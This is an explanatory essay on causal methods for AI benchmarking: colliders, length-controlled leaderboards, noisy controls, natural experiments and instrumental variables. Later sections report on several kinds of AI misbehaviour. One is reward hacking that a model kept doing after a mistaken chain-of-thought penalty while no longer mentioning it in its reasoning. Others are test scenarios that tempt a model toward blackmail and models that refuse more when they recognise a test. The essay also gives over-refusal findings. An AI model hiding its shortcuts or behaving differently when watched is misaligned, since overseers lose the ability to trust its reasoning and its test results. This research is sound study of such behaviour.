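A researcher can often tell the two cases apart by measuring capability before the developer applies the method. Many published capability scores come from finished models, and controlling for those can introduce a new error. Suppose safety training lowers the capability index by 5 points, and two finished models both score 70 but only one had the training. That model must have scored 75 before safety training, so it had better pretraining than the other. If each point of capability from pretraining also adds half a point of safety, the comparison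 overstates the effect of safety training by 2.5 points. The finished model's capability is a collider because safety training and pretraining both affect it.

For some risks, the capability itself is the danger. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it could help someone design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Controlling WMDP scores for capability would remove most of what the benchmark is meant to detect.

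### What newer studies found

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks of the same kind, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Refusal benchmarks were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the two kinds of refusal benchmark ranked models in nearly opposite orders.

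They also examined BBQ, whose accuracy score is often the only measure of bias that developers report for new commercial models. One question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. They found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks.

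In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that act through software tools. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Among about 20 models, more capable ones did better on ordinary agent tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse on fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). When they expanded the second comparison to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. Among models from the same developer, it averaged −0.14, and the corresponding average for resistance to jailbreaks was 0.26. These averages come from only six developers, some with as few as four models, but they suggest that capability alone doesn't determine how a model behaves on such tests.

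One of their benchmarks, AgentHarm, shows why the choice of control depends on the question. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on GPQA. It may have been unwilling to do harm, or too weak to succeed. Weakness can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral-Nemo scored even lower on GPQA and had a safety score of only 0.35. Controlling for capability helps separate the two explanations, but someone who only wants to know how much harm the agent would do should not control for it.

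### Are longer answers better or just longer?

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models alike, even when the benchmarks were supposed to measure different things. One possible reason is that such judges have biases, the best known of which is scoring long answers higher.

AlpacaEval tests a model on 805 questions. A version of GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 prefers the tested model's answer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same questions with an added instruction to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. Only the instruction changed, so this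 is close to an experiment. It shows that a developer could add many points to a model's win rate by making the model wordier.

To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fitted a regression with three terms:

chance of winning = σ(model term + length term + question term)

model term = θ_m − θ_b

length term = φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation)

question term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

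The S-shaped curve σ turns the sum into a probability. The θs are the general strengths of the new model m and the baseline b. The function tanh levels off, so a large difference in length affects the prediction little more than a moderate one, and φ measures how much length matters for the new model. The last term accounts for question x being harder for one model than for the other. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions to get the corrected win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

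Controlling for answer length narrowed the range of the baseline model's win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%, while one open model that wrote very long answers fell 8 places. The correlation with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although chance could explain that improvement (p = 0.07).

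Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, asks users to compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction to its leaderboard:

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold text + γ₄ × lists)

The βs are the models' strengths. Each style variable is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values, so a 20-word gap counts as large between answers of 20 and 40 words but as very small between answers of 500 and 520. The table shows how some models' overall ranks changed.

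| Model | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

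Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, also controlled for emojis and tone. Rankings shifted again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick falling and Claude 3.7 rising.

Arena still maintains a style-controlled ranking for text. In 2026 a maintainer added a recent Gemini model to the published data after a user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that it was missing. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard has ranked models without style control by default since August 2025, because style affects votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena added two other controls for votes collected in the middle of a conversation, one for users' tendency to favour the answer on the left and one for an advantage to models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. These controls are easier to justify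 than a control for length, because neither adjusts for something the model does in its answer.

Dubois and colleagues call length an undesirable mediator, which is more accurate than LMSYS's term, confounder, because a model determines how long its answers are, and the length then affects the vote. Controlling for length therefore gives a direct effect, the part of a model's advantage that doesn't depend on length. Whether that is the right quantity to measure depends on whether length biases the judges or is part of what makes an answer good.

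There is good evidence that judges are biased. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave people and language models deliberately flawed answers to judge. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that the preferences of language-model judges don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If judges reward length for its own sake, an uncorrected leaderboard encourages developers to pad their models' answers.

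On the other hand, LMSYS gives the example that explaining its reasoning could make an answer both longer and better. Users may also want a particular style. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

In a made-up example, each extra 100 words raises a model's win rate by 4 points, 3 from useful explanation and 1 from the judge's preference for long answers. If a model writes 200 words more than its rival, a regression that controls for length removes 8 points from its lead, although only 2 are due to bias. The regression can't separate the two effects because answers with more explanation are also longer. An experiment could separate them by adding padding to some answers without changing their content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

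Controlling for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers that were about as long as the baseline's. A simple version of the correction attributed the bad results to the short length of the answers and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They now limit how much the length term can explain, which reduces the win rate to 12.2%.

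### When the control is a poor measure

Controlling for the right variable works only as well as researchers can measure it. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) use the example of ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days of data in which temperature was the only link between the two. The raw correlation was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, controlling for the ratings left a significant but false link 92% of the time.

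The ratings had a reliability of 0.4, meaning 40% of their variation reflected the actual temperature and the rest was noise. Days with the same rating could still differ in temperature, and the hotter ones had more ice cream sales and more deaths.

The same thing can happen with capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the amount of safety data in a model's training has a correlation of 0.7 with its true capability, and that its safety score has a correlation of 0.8 with capability. Capability is a common cause of both, and the data has no effect on the score. The data and the score will still have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The correlation that remains after controlling for a third variable is called a partial correlation:

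partial correlation = (r_ds − r_dc × r_sc) ÷ √((1 − r_dc²)(1 − r_sc²))

Here d is the safety data, s the safety score and c the control. With true capability as the control, the top line is 0.56 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0, so nothing remains. But researchers have only an index of capability. If its reliability is 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, its correlation with true capability is √0.8, or about 0.894. Its correlations with the data and the score are then 0.626 and 0.716, and the result is:

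(0.56 − 0.626 × 0.716) ÷ √((1 − 0.392)(1 − 0.512)) = 0.112 ÷ 0.545 ≈ 0.21

A researcher would conclude that safety data helps even after controlling for capability, although it has no effect. Testing more models would make the mistake more convincing, because a correlation of 0.21 would usually not be significant with 30 models but almost certainly would be with 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found that larger samples generally produce more false findings when the control is noisy.

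If researchers know the reliability, they can correct for measurement error. In this example, dividing the product of the two correlations by 0.8 gives 0.56 − 0.448 ÷ 0.8 = 0. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which build measurement error into the analysis, but these models also depend on assumptions about how large the error is and where it comes from. Averaging more tests doesn't help if they all leave out the same ability. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge but not planning or tool use, so AI models with equal scores may still differ in the abilities that matter most for agents.

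### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

Since some confounding may always remain, researchers can work out how much would erase a result, as Cinelli and Hazlett did for the study of injury and attitudes to peace in Darfur. This is called sensitivity analysis. Cinelli and Hazlett also proposed a single summary figure for it, the robustness value:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f² = r² ÷ (1 − r²)

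Here r is the partial correlation between treatment and outcome. The robustness value is the share of the variation in both that an unmeasured confounder would have to explain, after accounting for the measured variables, to reduce the estimate to zero. For the Darfur result, it is 13.9%. Cinelli and Hazlett found that even a confounder three times as strongly related to injury and attitudes as a person's sex, which they had measured, would not erase the result.

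The robustness value for the false correlation of 0.21 between safety data and safety scores is about 19%. Few single variables explain that much variation, but the missing confounder in this example is the part of capability that the index failed to measure. It explains 16% of the remaining variation in safety data and 23% of the remaining variation in safety scores, which together are just enough to account for the whole correlation.

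The robustness value measures how strong a confounder would have to be to explain away a result, but researchers still have to judge whether one that strong exists. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm scores and resistance to jailbreaks after controlling for MMLU and GPQA. If we treat their rankings as ordinary scores, the robustness value is about 63%. A confounder that strong would be implausible in most studies, but refusal training is an obvious candidate here. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so how much its developer trained it to refuse them could explain most of the variation in both.

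## Can training schedules, cutoffs and accidents serve as natural experiments?

Control variables can remove only measured confounders. A natural experiment can also deal with unmeasured ones, because a rule, schedule or accident assigns the treatment almost at random, regardless of the engineers' skill or the quality of their data. Language model training offers several candidates. Software shuffles the training text into a random order. The developers of a tokeniser, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads, stop adding pieces at a round number. Developers also stop collecting data on a set date, and they sometimes make mistakes. Some of these candidates come close to a real experiment, and others are only suggestive.

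### Comparing changes instead of levels

The random order of the training text is the natural experiment closest to a lottery. Developers train a model on one batch of text after another and often go through the whole collection only once, so at any point the texts the model has already been trained on are a random selection. Researchers can use this to measure memorisation, which is how much training on a text changes the model's ability to predict that text.

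Comparing the model's loss on a text before and after training on it would not be enough, because the model also gets better at predicting text in general. Difference-in-differences subtracts this general improvement, using an untreated group to estimate it:

effect = (change in the treated group) − (change in the untreated group)

In this invented example, a lower loss means better prediction:

| | Loss before the batch | Loss after the batch | Fall in loss |
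|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the batch | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Text the model has not reached | 3.10 | 2.80 | 0.30 |

Memorisation accounts for 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. A before-and-after comparison would have given 0.50. Comparing the two texts only after the batch would have given 0.30, because the text in the batch was slightly easier from the start.

The method allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes parallel trends: without the treatment, the treated group would have changed as much as the untreated group did. Suppose the batch was mostly computer code, and at that stage the model was improving faster on code than on other text. Its loss on the batch might have fallen by 0.40 anyway, and memorisation would then account for only 0.10. Nobody can test the assumption directly, because it concerns something that did not happen, but a researcher can check whether the two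 losses fell at the same rate before the model trained on the batch. LaLonde's job-training data would have failed such a check, because the women's earnings had dropped sharply just before the programme.

The method also assumes that the treatment has no effect before it happens. People who expect a place on a job training programme, for example, may stop looking for work before it starts. A language model cannot anticipate its next batch, but a similar problem would arise if the same text had appeared earlier in training, because the model would already have memorised some of it.

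### Memorisation in the Pythia models

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci et al., 2024) applied this method to Pythia, a group of eight language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published the prepared training data and a copy of each model saved every 1,000 training steps. Lesci and colleagues could therefore look up when a model was trained on a given text and test the copies saved just before and just after. They used the versions trained on data with duplicates removed, so the text was less likely to have appeared earlier in training.

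Testing every text would have required too much computation, so the researchers sampled about 16,300 sequences of roughly 2,000 tokens each. The models had never trained on 2,000 of these sequences, which served as the untreated group. At 96 points during the first pass through the training data, the researchers measured how well each model predicted each sequence.

Because the order was random, simply comparing trained with untrained text would also have worked in principle. But developers sometimes remove duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out text, so the two may differ slightly. Difference-in-differences removes any such difference that stays constant. It is also more precise, because some texts are always easier to predict than others and subtracting the earlier measurements cancels much of that variation.

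The models memorised text to some degree immediately after training on it. Memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, while the smallest retained nothing measurable. On average, it levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on a text. By the end of the first pass, memorisation of many batches was too small to distinguish from zero, and the most recent batches were the best remembered. Lesci and colleagues suggest that developers put a text early in training if they want to use it without the model memorising it. They also found that the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model, which could save developers an expensive test.

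Lesci and colleagues claim in their abstract that data order and learning rate determine memorisation, but the random order of the data supports only part of this claim. Because the order was random, we can conclude that training on a text caused the extra improvement on that text, and we can compare early batches with late ones. But the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, followed a fixed schedule. It fell steadily after a short warm-up, so late batches always had a low learning rate. Their hypothesis that small late updates overwrite less of what the model has just learned is plausible, but testing it would require training runs with different schedules.

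The finding about order also conflicts with earlier work by Pythia's developers, who found that a text's position in the training order made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues think the disagreement comes from different measures and statistical methods. Their results cover one group of models trained on English text. Because the results are averages over batches, they can't show whether a model memorised a particular document.

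A researcher could use the same design to study accidental contamination, without planting answers as *LeakScale* did. If benchmark questions turned up in a known batch, the researcher could compare the model's accuracy on leaked and unleaked questions before and after that batch. This would measure memorisation of the leaked questions but could miss most of the leak's effect on the benchmark score. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the MuSR questions, accuracy rose by almost as much on the other half, so difference-in-differences would estimate the training's effect as close to zero. The method is only valid if the other half would have improved by that much anyway, which is not the case when training on one half also raises accuracy on the other.

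### Just inside and just outside a vocabulary

Regression discontinuity suits treatments that depend on a cutoff. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80 in an exam. Applicants who score 95 differ from those who score 60 in many ways, but those who score 80 are much like those who score 79. If earnings later in life jump at 80, the scholarship is the likely cause. The equation is:

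outcome = f(score) + effect × T

T is 1 for people who get the scholarship and 0 for the rest, and f is a smooth curve that describes how the outcome changes with the exam score. The method assumes continuity, meaning that without the scholarship, average earnings would not jump at the cutoff. This assumption can fail if the university also gives everyone above 80 better housing, or if examiners push favoured applicants from 79 to 80.

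*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) used such a cutoff to study tokenisers. A tokeniser splits text into pieces, often called subwords, from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, the model receives it as one piece. Otherwise it may receive "he" and "llo". The paper estimates how much a trained model's probability for a string of characters rises when the string has its own piece. A perfect model would give the string the same probability either way.

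Comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with those outside would be badly confounded, because tokenisers select pieces for properties such as how common they are. But they select them in a strict order. In byte-pair encoding, the most familiar method, the program starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a collection of text, merges the pair into a new piece, and repeats. Developers decide in advance how many pieces to add, for example 32,000. If the program continues past that number, it lists the pieces that would have come next.

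The 31,999th and 32,001st pieces got their ranks by the same rule and had almost equal counts when the program chose them. Developers did not set the limit at 32,000 to include one and exclude the other. Strings near the limit should therefore be alike except for whether they are in the vocabulary, and that difference probably explains any jump in the model's predictions there.

Lesci and colleagues trained their own models and compared strings within a window of 5,000 ranks around the limit. In a model with 57 million parameters, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72, compared with an estimated −10.60 if they had not had their own piece. The difference of 2.88 nats (natural-log units) corresponds to a probability about 17.8 times as high. The effect was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7, at 850 million parameters and similar at 340 million, so it may not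 keep shrinking as models grow.

A narrow window makes the strings more alike but leaves fewer of them, while a wide one makes the estimate depend more on choosing the right curve for f. In this study the estimates were unstable when the window contained fewer than 500 strings and stabilised with at least 1,000 on each side of the limit. More flexible curves gave similar results to a straight line. A different tokeniser, WordPiece, gave an effect of 2.51 nats, so the result does not depend on byte-pair encoding.

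The change in the effect during training is harder to explain. An untrained model gives every piece roughly the same probability, so with a vocabulary of V pieces, a string has a probability of about 1/V as one piece and 1/V² as two. The effect therefore starts at about log V, which is 10.4 nats for 32,000 pieces. It dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps, as expected, but then slowly grew again while the model's predictions improved.

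Regression discontinuity gives the effect only at the cutoff, which here means fairly rare strings. The effect was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 pieces, perhaps because strings near that cutoff are more common and the model is trained to predict them more often. It may well be different for the most common words. Lesci and colleagues measured probabilities and did not test any benchmarks, but their result suggests a problem for cloze evaluation, because an option could look more probable merely by being a single piece in one model's vocabulary and two in another's.

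### Problems published after training ended

The date on which a developer stops collecting training data looks like another useful cutoff. A model can't have memorised a problem published after that date, so if its accuracy is lower on later problems, contamination may have raised its scores on older ones. Roberts and colleagues made this argument in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) and called training cutoffs a natural experiment. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data mostly ended in September 2021, on problems from CodeForces and from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. Among problems from before the cutoff, the models were more likely to solve those that appeared more often on the code-sharing site GitHub, even after adjustment for difficulty. Among later problems, this association disappeared.

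Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still use the method. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps collecting new problems from programming contests and records their dates, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than a model's training data. Jain and colleagues found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after about September 2023 than on older ones.

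Accuracy can fall after the cutoff even without contamination. Contest organisers may set harder problems in response to better contestants and better AI. On questions that depend on current knowledge, such as how to use a new version of a software library, a model may fail because it has not seen the new facts, even if its scores on older questions were fair.

Comparing only problems from just before and just after the cutoff, as in regression discontinuity, would make difficulty less of a concern, but it would also remove most of the difference in exposure, which is the treatment. People publish solutions and discussions for months after a contest, so exposure declines gradually for problems released closer to the cutoff. A problem from a week before the cutoff may be hardly more common in the training data than one from a week after. A wider window restores the difference in exposure but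 also brings back the difference in difficulty.

Human results offer one check. If contestants of the same standard solved the newer problems as often as the older ones, difficulty is a less likely explanation, although a problem can become harder for a model without becoming harder for people. A second model with a later cutoff offers another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A's data ends in June 2025 and model B's in June 2026:

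| | Problems from the year before June 2025 | Problems from the year after June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | −20 points |
| Model B | 74% | 66% | −8 points |

Both sets of problems are older than model B's cutoff, so model B's 8-point fall serves as an estimate of the increase in difficulty. Difference-in-differences then attributes the other 12 points of model A's fall to lack of exposure. People have had less time to discuss the newer problems, so part of model B's fall could also come from less exposure, and the 12-point estimate may be too low. It may be too high if model B is better at hard problems and loses less when difficulty rises.

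The researcher could check for the second fault by comparing the models on problems from 2023 and 2024, which both could have seen. If model A's accuracy falls much more than model B's over that period too, the trends are not parallel. Repeating the analysis at false cutoffs, dates at which no model's data ended, would also help. If a similar gap appears at several of them, something other than the training data must be causing it.

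The GitHub result of Roberts and colleagues is useful because it goes beyond a single fall in accuracy. Models did better on popular problems from before the cutoff, but not on popular problems from after it. If popular problems were simply easier in ways that the difficulty ratings miss, models should have done better on them in both periods. However, new problems have had less time to spread, so they may vary less in popularity, which would make an association harder to detect.

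### A penalty applied by mistake

Accidents can reveal the effects of treatments that developers would avoid using on purpose. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut that doesn't do the task as intended. A programming model might, for example, write code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. If developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it might stop taking them or only stop mentioning them.

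Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) briefly analyzes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. Between the start and the end of training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

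The 61% drop is in the model's wording, and openly acknowledged shortcuts probably fell by much less. Suppose, for illustration, that the model took 100 shortcuts in a given period at the start and 126 in a period of the same length at the end, matching the 26% rise in typical features. Silent shortcuts then rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell from about 89 to 80, or 10%. Much of the missing vocabulary may therefore be due to shorter discussions of shortcuts, different wording, or fewer cases in which the model considered a shortcut and rejected it.

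These figures compare the start of one run with its end, and other things also change during training. Models may learn more shortcuts, and their reasoning may become shorter. A similar run, done after Google had removed the grader's access to the reasoning, is a more informative comparison. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run. Subtracting this change of about zero from the 61% fall in the first run can be interpreted as difference-in-differences, though Google does not use the term. The result is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

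The evidence about silent shortcuts is weaker. A model can take more shortcuts without mentioning hacking more often, so the constant number of mentions in the second run does not imply that the share of silent shortcuts stayed the same. The figures also do not show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of hacking, which might have happened anyway. They do show that talk of hacking can fall sharply when hacking itself does not, so a developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

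With only one run of each kind, we also can't tell how much two runs with identical settings would have differed by chance. Google may also have changed other things besides correcting the mistake before the second run. Still, a mistake like this has one advantage over an ordinary comparison of models. Nobody chose to penalise this run's reasoning in response to the model's behaviour, so its earlier behaviour is unlikely to be a confounder. Google could strengthen the result cheaply by repeating both runs several times at this small scale and randomly assigning the penalty.

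Similar accidents have had less visible effects. In 2026, OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reported that graders had seen the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), in some reinforcement learning (RL) runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* said that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

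The two companies' results do not necessarily conflict. A penalty aimed at shortcuts may put much more pressure on what a model writes about them than a grader does when it happens to see the reasoning while judging something else. Models also differ in how easily they can change their written reasoning, and Cheng notes that Gemini models tend to have more control over it than OpenAI's. Either difference could explain why one accident had a large effect and the other had no clear one.

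An untreated group is also harder to find among released models. GPT-5.5 was not affected by OpenAI's mistake, but it differs from GPT-5.4 Thinking in many other ways, so comparing the two would bring back the confounding that a natural experiment is supposed to avoid. A later model may also be partly treated. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that if a developer uses an affected model's reasoning to start training a new one, the new model could partly inherit the tendency to hide things.

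### Why outsiders rarely find such cases

To measure memorisation from batch order, a researcher needs the training data, the order in which the model was trained on it, and copies of the model from throughout training. Outsiders usually lack these records. Pythia's are public, but most commercial developers release only the finished model or access to it. They may withhold the data because it is commercially valuable or legally sensitive.

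Even open projects leave out records that seem useless at the time. Lesci and colleagues wanted to study tokenisation in existing models but could not find out which pieces of text had narrowly missed the vocabulary. Developers typically don't publish a ranking of these pieces, even for very open model families such as Pythia and OLMo, and outsiders often can't reconstruct it from the published details. The researchers had to train new tokenisers and models, so most of their evidence comes from small models. A developer could have produced and published the ranking by letting the program that builds the tokeniser run a little longer.

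Errors are the hardest to study from outside, because only the developer can know about them, and sometimes even the developer doesn't. OpenAI used a new automated system to find its mistake after it had released the affected models. Companies also decide which errors to analyse and what to publish, so the published accidents may not be typical. A company might be more willing to report an error that did no visible harm, or might investigate only after noticing strange behaviour. If developers published a log of training errors, with the dates, the affected runs and the nearest unaffected runs, outsiders could study the cases that nobody had thought interesting enough to write up.

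## Can an instrumental variable show what causes a model's behaviour?

Sometimes a lottery or an accident changes people's chance of getting a treatment, but their own choices and circumstances also affect whether they get it. Economists can still use the lottery or accident to estimate the treatment's effect, and they call it an instrumental variable, or instrument. AI researchers do something similar when they change a model's internal state to find out what causes its behaviour, though they rarely describe it that way.

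### The Vietnam draft lottery

Studies disagreed about whether military service in the Vietnam era lowered men's later earnings, partly because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist. Angrist (1990), in *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery*, avoided this problem by using the draft lottery. Officials randomly assigned each date of birth a number from 1 to 365. The Defense Department later announced a ceiling, 195 for men born in 1950, and could draft only men with numbers at or below it.

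The lottery did not settle who served. Many eligible men failed the medical or aptitude tests, and many exempt men volunteered. Among white men born in 1950, 35.3% of the eligible men served and 19.3% of the others, a difference of 15.9 points before rounding. In 1981 the eligible men earned $488 less on average. Because the numbers were random, this gap estimates the effect of being eligible. If eligibility lowered earnings only by making men more likely to serve, then 15.9 points of extra service caused the whole loss, and the cost of serving was:

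$488 ÷ 0.159 ≈ $3,070 a year

The standard error of this estimate was about half its size, so Angrist combined data from several birth years and four years of earnings. The combined estimate was a loss of about 15% of white men's annual earnings in the early 1980s.

*Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-Era Conscription* (Angrist, Chen and Song, 2011) uses better records of who served to compare the lottery estimates with an ordinary regression. For the 1970s, the regression showed white veterans earning slightly more than other men, while the lottery estimate was a loss of roughly 15%. For the 1980s, both methods gave a loss of about 10%. By the early 1990s the lottery estimate was close to zero, but the regression still showed a loss of about 8% for the 1990s. An economist with only the regression could not have known that it was badly wrong for the 1970s and about right for the 1980s.

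### What the ratio measures

*Instrumental Variables* (Imbens, 2014) sets out four conditions for reading such a ratio as a causal effect. The instrument must change the chance of treatment (relevance). It must share no causes with the outcome, which a fair lottery ensures. It must affect the outcome only through the treatment (the exclusion restriction). It must also never push anyone away from the treatment (monotonicity), which would fail if some men who served while exempt would have avoided service if eligible.

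The ratio follows from these conditions. Some men would serve whatever their lottery number, and others would stay out whatever their number. The lottery doesn't change whether these men serve, so under the exclusion restriction it can't change their earnings either. Any earnings gap between eligible and exempt men must come from the compliers, who serve if they are eligible and stay out if they are not. Therefore:

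gap in average outcome = share of compliers × average effect on compliers

Only compliers respond to the lottery, so their share equals the gap in treatment rates. Dividing by it gives the ratio estimator:

average effect on compliers = gap in average outcome ÷ gap in treatment rate

Among white men born in 1950, about 19% would have served whatever their lottery number, 65% would not have served either way, and 16% were compliers, who served only if the lottery made them eligible for the draft. The estimate applies only to the compliers. Military service may have affected men who would have volunteered without a draft differently, and the lottery provides no information about the effect on them.

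Researchers have to argue for the exclusion restriction because the data can't confirm it. Some students reportedly stayed in college to avoid the draft. If men with low lottery numbers did this more often, eligibility also affected their earnings through education. In other data, Angrist had found no relationship between lottery numbers and traits besides veteran status. He also pointed out that extra schooling raises earnings, so this path would make the estimated earnings loss from service too small. The education grants that veterans received, by contrast, resulted from service, so they are a mediator and part of its total effect.

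Researchers can also create an instrument by randomising encouragement. Imbens describes an experiment in which randomly chosen doctors received a letter reminding them to vaccinate their patients against flu. The letter raised the vaccination rate by 11.9 points and lowered the share of patients who went to hospital for flu-related reasons by 1.5 points. Among patients whose vaccination depended on the letter, vaccination therefore reduced that share by an estimated 12.5 points or so. A simple comparison would have found no benefit, because 8.5% of both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients went to hospital, perhaps because doctors vaccinated the patients at greatest risk. But the estimate has a standard error of 9 points, so the true effect could be zero, and the letter may also have prompted doctors to take other precautions.

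### Does recognising a test make a model refuse?

Developers often test a model's safety by sending it harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. If the model refuses more often when it recognises a test, its score overstates how safely it will behave with real users. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. When a model writes out its reasoning, this recognition sometimes appears there, for example as a remark that the user may be testing it.

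Stated awareness of being tested and refusal often occur together. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) sent each of 440 potentially harmful requests three times to QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. The model mentioned a test in its reasoning in 108 of the 1,320 responses. It refused in 93.5% of those cases, compared with about 56.5% of the others.

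Much of this 37-point gap could come from the requests themselves. A crude, obviously harmful request looks more like a test than a subtle one, and a model is also more likely to refuse it for other reasons. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models were 13 to 27 points more likely to classify a conversation as an evaluation when the prompt resembled an AI researcher's writing, and that training models to be more sycophantic made them more sensitive to signs of an evaluation. A general tendency to please could therefore also cause both awareness and cautious behaviour.

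Comparing different responses to the same prompt would remove these differences between prompts, but not every confounder. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cut off Qwen 3 32B's reasoning before a sentence about safety testing and let the model continue from there. The model refused in 76.3% of the continuations that mentioned testing again and in 67.2% of the others. The paper does not treat its comparisons of such groups as causal, because the groups probably differed in other ways that affect refusal.

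A researcher could instead tell the model that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that this explicit cue raised refusal of harmful requests by an average of 13.8 points across four models and six languages. That is good evidence that an obvious safety test can make a model look safer. But the cue is a doubtful instrument for awareness, because a model may respond to it as an instruction to be careful. Refusal of harmless requests also rose, by 3.9 points, so some of the effect may be general caution.

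### Shifting awareness from inside the model

Researchers have therefore tried to change awareness inside the model while leaving the prompt alone. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add or subtract a pattern in these numbers that they associate with being tested. This shift can be interpreted as an instrument, although the AI papers discussed here do not describe it that way. The shift then corresponds to the lottery number, awareness to military service, and refusal to earnings. The researchers choose the shift themselves, so it has no causes in common with refusal, but the exclusion restriction is much harder to defend.

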